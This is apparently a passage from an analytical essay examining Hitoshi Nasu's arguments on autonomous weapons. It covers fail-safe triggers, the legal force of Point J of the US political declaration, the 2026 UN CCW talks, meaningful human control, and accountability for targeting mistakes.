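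Nasu returned to the problem in the November 2023 Lieber Institute post and criticized the obvious triggers. A time limit may come too late because the weapon's performance can degrade well before the limit expires, while a very short limit may make the weapon useless. A trigger based on loss of human control would remove one of the main advantages of autonomy, the ability to keep working when an enemy jams communications. A trigger based on "unintended behavior" is difficult to calibrate because many things, including enemy action, can make a weapon lose some function or appear to.

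The landmine rule relies on a time limit, and the contact-mine rule on loss of control. Nasu accepts the principle behind these precedents but rejects the two triggers, which made the rules simple to apply.

Nasu instead points to the moment when a weapon can no longer identify its intended targets or distinguish them from civilians. The post gives the example of a swarm of grenade-carrying drones under Legion-X, an Israeli control system. Nasu thinks states could plausibly demand high reliability from such weapons at all times and treat even slight degradation as a reason to stop them. A Nova 2 that loses only its ability to avoid obstacles while mapping a building would not need such a strict rule. The view that states could demand high reliability is hard to reconcile with the 2021 post, in which Nasu criticised Canada for seeking a "high degree" of reliability from autonomous weapons.

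Nasu expects designers to need "safeguard metrics" that sort failures into classes and assign a response to each, but offers no numbers. The landmine figures show what a metric can look like, though they are much easier to test, because an engineer can lay a thousand mines and count how many still work after 120 days. A drone would have to detect during flight that its recognition had become unreliable, and software that confidently mistakes a crane for a rocket launcher gives no warning. Blurred images or disagreement between drones might serve as indirect signs. A time limit is crude, but it works even when the drone's software fails, so it is worth keeping as a backstop.

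### Could Point J bind states?

In February 2023, the United States unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of guidelines that prompted the 2023 post. Forty-six states had endorsed the declaration by that November. Under Point J, states "should implement appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

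Nasu reasons that if safeguards only stop weapons that would otherwise break the law, they merely implement existing rules in good faith. But unintended behaviour can be lawful, as when a drone wanders over an empty field without attacking anyone. By promising safeguards against such behaviour too, states appear to accept a restriction that the law does not yet impose. Nasu sees two ways this restriction might become binding.

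One possibility is that the endorsement counts as a unilateral declaration. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests because its officials had publicly expressed a clear and specific intention to do so. Nasu suggests that Point J might be read this way, depending on its text, the circumstances and other states' reactions.

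The comparison is weak. France had promised to stop one identifiable activity, whereas Point J leaves each state to decide what is "appropriate" and gives deactivation only as an example. The Court also said that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted restrictively. Nasu acknowledges that the Declaration was not intended as a binding agreement and that the word "should" confirms its political character, so it is difficult to find an intention to be bound.

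Customary law is the more promising route. A customary rule needs both general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. Nasu argues that if the endorsing states built safeguards to one technical standard, their practice could become uniform and widespread enough to form a rule. The rule would then also bind China, Iran and Russia unless they expressed dissent. Nasu considers this strategically useful because the endorsing states may adopt safeguards as policy anyway.

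But when states adopt safeguards as policy, their practice doesn't show that they believe the law requires them. The common standard would also have to exist first, and it depends on metrics that Nasu says designers still need to develop. A government could also dissent easily, as the UN talks showed in 2026.

### The UN talks and the case against a ban

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the group did not have to decide whether the instrument would be binding.

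The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, came close to Nasu's proposals. Under the draft, states should ensure that they can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. They should also limit its target types, duration, area and number of engagements. The draft prohibited weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, but these design measures, like Point J, were worded only with "should".

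The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The post's subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?", raises a reasonable doubt. In a machine-made United Nations transcript of the group's last day, Turkey says that the elements create no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It also explicitly resists Nasu's customary route, saying that accepting the elements does not mean acknowledging them as settled customary law.

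The chair also explained that a weapon falls within the group's category if it can identify, select and engage targets, whatever its designers intended. But the text apparently treats a weapon differently if it attacks a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. A Hunter 2-S that can only pursue its operator's target might therefore fall outside the category, and any safeguards attached to the category would not apply to it.

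Governments discussed the report the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, so the December draft is not a reliable guide to the final wording. Austria still wanted to negotiate a protocol based on what remained. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

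Supporters of a treaty then tried to set a deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

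The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, but did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

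Nasu and Korpela had predicted something like this in 2022. They argued that weapons treaties are feasible only when states share a political interest, and that states investing heavily in autonomy were unlikely to accept a ban. In their view, any treaty would either be too vague to matter or stifle useful technology. It would not bind states that stayed out, and states that joined would give up weapons that could be decisive in a future war.

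The prediction about the major powers has held up well. But Nasu's alternative faces the same obstacle, because a government that blocks a treaty can also object to a customary rule while it is forming. Nasu was too pessimistic about further debate on matters such as definition. In 2021, Nasu thought it was unlikely to break the deadlock, but five years later the experts agreed on a provisional description of the weapons.

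The claim that existing law is enough is more questionable. Nasu and Korpela write that a new treaty would add nothing if it covered only indiscriminate or egregious uses, which are already illegal. That is largely true, but a treaty could also require the safeguards that Nasu believes go beyond existing law. In 2021 Nasu accepted that negotiators might agree on a duty to build in safeguards, but he considered a new binding instrument premature and unnecessary until research had established how accurate the weapons must be and when their safeguards should activate. Negotiators could commission that research while drafting a protocol. The humanitarian argument is also directed at a complete ban, whereas a protocol along the lines of the December draft would permit weapons that can comply with the law, and could require the abort functions that Nasu and Korpela fear a ban would prevent.

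Under the consensus rule, any one country can block such a protocol. Treaty supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe a new UN forum on military AI. Russia told the September meeting that taking autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive. Russia could not veto a treaty made elsewhere, but the treaty would bind Russia only if it joined.

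## Where must a human decide, and who answers for mistakes?

Any treaty on autonomous weapons would have to settle how much of an attack people must decide themselves. In a June 2021 Lieber Institute post, Nasu says the necessary human decisions come before launch.

Suppose an officer releases armed drones at six in the morning over a stretch of enemy trench that civilians have left. The officer has chosen a small warhead, set the boundaries of the search area, restricted the targets to people carrying rifles and set the drones to stop after two hours. At 7:20 one of them dives at a man, although no human chose him or the moment of the strike. On Nasu's account, the attack can still be lawful, provided that the officer's decisions before launch were sound and the drones can spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

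### Which judgements does the law leave to people?

The ICRC's October 2025 paper argues in detail against leaving legal judgements to a weapon, but it does not claim that existing law always requires someone to approve the strike at 7:20. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the ICRC holds that people must make their legal assessments beforehand, and that the attack begins when the officer activates the drones. At six o'clock the officer must therefore assess every strike the drones might make, whoever triggers it, across the whole area and the full two hours, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable changes.

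The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough to rely on. In a summary added in March 2026, it wrote that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It notes that Article 57 addresses several precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It also argues that a person's legal status can depend on intent and context, which nobody can reduce to numbers in a target profile. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

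In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, reads Article 57 much as Nasu does. Jensen argues that the article requires someone or something to complete an analysis, but does not require human judgement in targeting decisions. Autonomous systems may one day do that analysis at least as well as people. Jensen adds that states disagree too widely for anyone to claim that the law already prohibits weapons that select targets without human involvement.

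In reply, the ICRC cites the UN expert group's 2019 statement that human judgement is "essential" to lawful use. But that statement does not specify when people must exercise this judgement, so Nasu could accept it too. Jensen's argument allows for a machine that can do the analysis, but it does not show that any existing drone can.

Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, offers a more detailed reading that creates difficulties for both sides. Sari, a professor at Nasu's former university, Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks:

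- gathering information about the target;
- assessing how reliable the information is;
- deciding whether the target is legally open to attack;
- confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one to which all this applies.

At six o'clock the officer can decide that enemy riflemen are lawful targets and set how confident the software must be, but cannot confirm anything about the man in the trench, because the drones have not found him yet. The drone has to do that at 7:20. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at activation. The same is true of proportionality, because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on the actual target.

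Sari argues that if the law barred machines from every part of this work, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, and the ICRC does not go that far. The ICRC could answer that matching a target to a profile is merely a technical task. That is a good answer for the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for enemy radars, because the hostile radar signal it detects is also what makes the radar a target. But it works badly for the man in the trench, because carrying a rifle does not settle whether he is a fighter or whether he is trying to surrender.

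Sari agrees with Nasu that Article 57 does not reserve verification to humans, but argues that people must verify the target if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. An officer with a working video link and enough time may therefore have to check the target before the drone strikes. Nasu's position is sound as a general statement of the law, but a commander must still use a human check that is available and would help.

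### Why Nasu calls human control a "hollow notion"

Campaigners coined the phrase "meaningful human control" early in their work against autonomous weapons. In the November 2023 Lieber Institute post, Nasu argues that diplomats liked it because they could interpret it in many ways. For the officer with the drones, it could mean approving each strike, being able to stop one, or only drawing the search area. Nasu thinks engineers and buyers need much more specific guidance. The post compares the phrase to the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, which arms negotiators debated in the 1920s and 1930s and eventually abandoned.

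Nasu prefers "systems of control", an approach that Australia proposed in 2019. It builds on the procedures that armed forces already use to keep their operations within law and policy, and it covers a weapon's whole life. Control measures would include managing the software's training data, assessing risks, testing the weapon before purchase, and providing safeguards that stop it if it malfunctions.

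Systems of control are a more practical approach, but they need not replace human control. According to Jensen, Britain told the UN talks in 2019 that many safeguards across a weapon's life together establish human control. Korpela, a roboticist and Nasu's co-author, said on the Inside West Point podcast that no commander wants a weapon that cannot be controlled. Both describe something close to systems of control while keeping the older term, "human control".

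The newer term can also be vague. Nasu concedes that Australia's 2019 version was "broad-brush", and listing the stages at which control applies does not settle how strict that control must be at any of them. A force could test its drones at every stage and still set a poor standard. The UN negotiators have not solved this either. Their chair's June 2026 draft called for an appropriate level of human judgement and control, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari observes that this could mean a person must carry out the assessment, or only that a person must answer for it.

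### A machine at the checkpoint

Nasu and Korpela try to be more specific, starting from rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and how its members may use force. On the podcast, Nasu explained that they want to develop technical parameters that engineers can program into the part of the system that regulates its autonomous functions, rather than copying the law books into a machine. Nasu said the idea came from an informal conversation with Korpela, as both knew that militaries already use rules of engagement to carry out missions within law and policy.

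Some orders should be easy to program into a drone. A ban on firing near a hospital can become a zone on its map. An order to fire only at people who show hostile intent is much harder to program, because the engineer must first decide how hostile intent appears on camera.

The academy's dean, who hosted the episode, raised a similar doubt, asking whether a machine could tell fighters from civilians when people themselves struggle to. Korpela answered with the example of a checkpoint where a machine works beside a soldier. As someone approaches, the two go through their rules of engagement together. The machine can take more risk than the soldier, and it need not respond with lethal force. The rules might even limit it to the steps that come before lethal force. The dean suggested that a machine would also be free of emotion, and Korpela added that it would be free of fear, uncertainty and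 fatigue.

In Korpela's example, a soldier may shoot at a car that fails to slow down because waiting could be fatal, whereas a machine can go up to the car and find out that the brakes have failed. The example is appealing because the machine allows more time. It does not support Nasu's broader claim about the moment of attack, however, because the soldier is present and may be the only one allowed to kill.

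The arrangement also depends on the soldier's willingness to overrule the machine. Automation bias, the excessive trust in software that Wolf warns about, could weaken that willingness. Suppose the machine wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 harmless drivers as threats. A soldier who examines every flagged driver and catches nine mistakes in ten leaves two drivers in danger. If the soldier accepts half of the flags without looking and checks the rest just as carefully, the number rises to 11.

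Automation bias is a problem for the view that a human signature on each strike is enough. According to Sari, some delegations at the UN talks worried that a weapon could fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon even if a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. Nasu can fairly reply that careful limits set in advance protect people better than a hurried approval just before a strike.

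But commanders can defer to machines at six o'clock as well, for instance by accepting a software assessment that an area is empty. Nasu said on the podcast that commanders must be able to trust these systems to operate lawfully. They also need to know when to distrust them. In the Council on Foreign Relations piece, Nasu and Korpela present autonomy as an extra check on human error. It can be one, as long as officers make their own judgements rather than simply adopting the software's answer.

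### Does the victim's dignity require a human decision?

Some critics would object to the strike at 7:20 even if the drone never made a mistake. They argue that a machine cannot respect human dignity because it does not understand what it means to kill someone. Nasu answers that many munitions already hit people without human intervention at the moment of engagement, and that armies have long sought weapons that work from further away. Long before drones, distance made it difficult to consider each victim individually. Nasu says this is why the law of armed conflict sets out objectively how to balance humanity against military necessity.

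Nasu then asks why a drone that picks out lawful targets with little or no harm to civilians should be less humane than long-range artillery, which hits people en masse and causes more incidental harm. Nasu thinks it is up to the critics to explain what they mean by humanity.

The comparison with artillery defeats one version of the dignity objection. If dignity requires someone to think about each person before killing them, an artillery barrage fails that test too. A critic could instead object to a machine sorting people by appearance and choosing which to kill. An artillery shell does not do that, so the comparison does not answer this objection. Nasu's question also assumes that the drone is accurate and can comply with the law, which is often the point in dispute.

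Artillery may not remain a safe benchmark, either. On the podcast, Korpela speculated that within 20 years it could be illegal to fire a traditional artillery round, because nobody can recall it. Nasu said there that critics had once predicted drone pilots would not feel the emotions of soldiers who kill at close range, and that later evidence suggested they do. But those pilots control the weapon throughout, while a drone working offline may have no one watching through its camera, so the evidence about pilots has little bearing on it.

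The ICRC does not examine the ethical argument in its 2025 paper, though one reason it gives for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that they are ethically unacceptable.

### Commanders, payloads and states

Nasu's claim that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap combines three points:

1. Commanders are always accountable for the means and methods of warfare they use, including weapons that operate without supervision.
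2. People choose the payload. Nasu and Korpela argue that autonomous functions cause no harm on their own, and that people decide whether to arm the system and with what. Through such decisions, each state remains accountable for authorising the weapon, for how it uses it and for where.
3. States must respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it, and they can take practical measures to do so when they use AI.

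These points show that people ordered the attack on behalf of a state, but not that anyone did wrong. The choice of payload is the least helpful in showing wrongdoing, because an officer who picks a small warhead decides the size of the explosion but not whom it will kill.

Nasu's 2020 chapter gives reason for caution about the practical measures. According to the University of Exeter's summary, Nasu found that weapons reviews are limited in scope, apparently because they cover only AI intended to injure, kill, destroy or damage. Software the officer uses to check that the trench area is empty might therefore enter service without review, although an error in it could be just as deadly. The chapter also criticises export controls. A seller concerned only with national security may never ask whether the buyer will confine the drones.

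In law, "accountable" can also refer to either a state's responsibility or a person's criminal guilt. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it, including that of its armed forces, breaches one of its obligations. This does not generally require proof that any one person had a guilty mind. A war crime, however, requires a mental element, such as intent or knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a drone cannot commit a crime, so this liability arises only if a person has committed one.

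Suppose the man at 7:20 was a farmer who had come back for some tools, and the drone mistook a shovel for a rifle. The answers depend on what people knew and did beforehand:

| Before the strike | Is the state responsible? | Is the officer guilty of a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer knew that farmers were there and that the drones could not tell them from soldiers | Yes | Probably |
| The officer had read a warning about shovels, thought farmers might return, and took the chance | Probably, if further precautions were feasible | Disputed |
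| The officer took every feasible precaution, but the army had skipped a test that would have revealed the fault | Possibly, for the failure to test | No |
| Everyone took every feasible precaution | Probably not | No |

Nasu's argument covers state responsibility much better than criminal guilt. If a programmer, a tester and an officer acting for the same state each make a small mistake, the state can be responsible for the result, but a criminal court cannot combine their mistakes to convict one of them. Autonomy moves more of the important choices to people who work months apart, so it could increase the number of deaths for which no individual is guilty, even though it does not change the rules on guilt.

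### How should courts judge a mistake?

In the Lieber Institute's *Judging Battlefield Conduct* (2025), Nasu rejects the view that recklessly attacking civilians is a war crime under customary law. Supporters of that view rely on the Yugoslav Tribunal's judgment in the *Galić* case and on an ICRC commentary. Nasu objects that commanders often know and accept that a lawful attack may harm civilians, and that a recklessness standard would make this a crime. He argues that a court should instead ask whether the evidence shows that the target could not have been a military objective, or that nothing could have justified the civilian casualties.

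Nasu's worry seems overstated, because criminal lawyers usually define recklessness as taking an *unjustified* risk, and a commander who accepts proportionate harm after all feasible precautions has a justification. The choice of standard matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. Nasu and Korpela write that it is a war crime to use such a weapon *knowing* that it cannot reliably be directed at lawful targets. Without a recklessness standard, an officer who suspects this but chooses not to ask might escape punishment.

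If everyone took every feasible precaution, it may be that nobody broke a rule in killing the farmer, and that is all "no accountability gap" would mean to the farmer's family. Nasu writes in the same post that targeting errors inevitably cause civilian casualties, and that failing to verify a target does not necessarily make the decision unreasonable if the attacker took the precautions feasible at the time. The law thus deals with honest error mainly through the duty to take precautions. It treats a soldier who mistakes a shovel for a rifle the same way, so autonomy did not create this gap.

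Nasu wants courts and fact-finding bodies to judge commanders on what they knew when they acted. The principle comes from the Nuremberg trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic, who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he thought Russian troops were pursuing him. They had not followed as he expected, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had judged the situation honestly.

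Nasu goes further and asks outside reviewers to defer to commanders' professional judgement, because reviewers often lack military training and access to secret intelligence, and commanders do not control the conditions in which they decide. He would therefore require clear and convincing evidence for a finding of violation. He accepts that deference may leave an accountability gap, but calls this an inherent limit of international law, which in war depends heavily on armies disciplining themselves. His position is consistent with the 2021 post, which denied only that *autonomous weapons* create a gap. But it makes the assurance that commanders are always accountable less comforting, since outside courts would seldom hold them to account.

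Neither the post nor the abstract of the journal article behind it, Nasu's *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, discusses autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how much Nasu would defer to software. The reasons for deference apply fairly well to the officer at six o'clock, particularly if the enemy is close, but poorly to the engineers, who had time to test the drone's confidence threshold and ask for advice when they chose it in an office months earlier.

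Nasu suggests that reviewers look for repeated errors that an army has failed to correct, since these can be evidence that it did not take feasible precautions. This approach would suit autonomous weapons well, because a fault in software is likely to recur and the drones' records could show when the army learned of it. After several similar mistakes, the army could hardly call another one unforeseeable. But reviewers would have to obtain those records, and Nasu notes that states need not hand over military intelligence unless the UN Security Council compels them.
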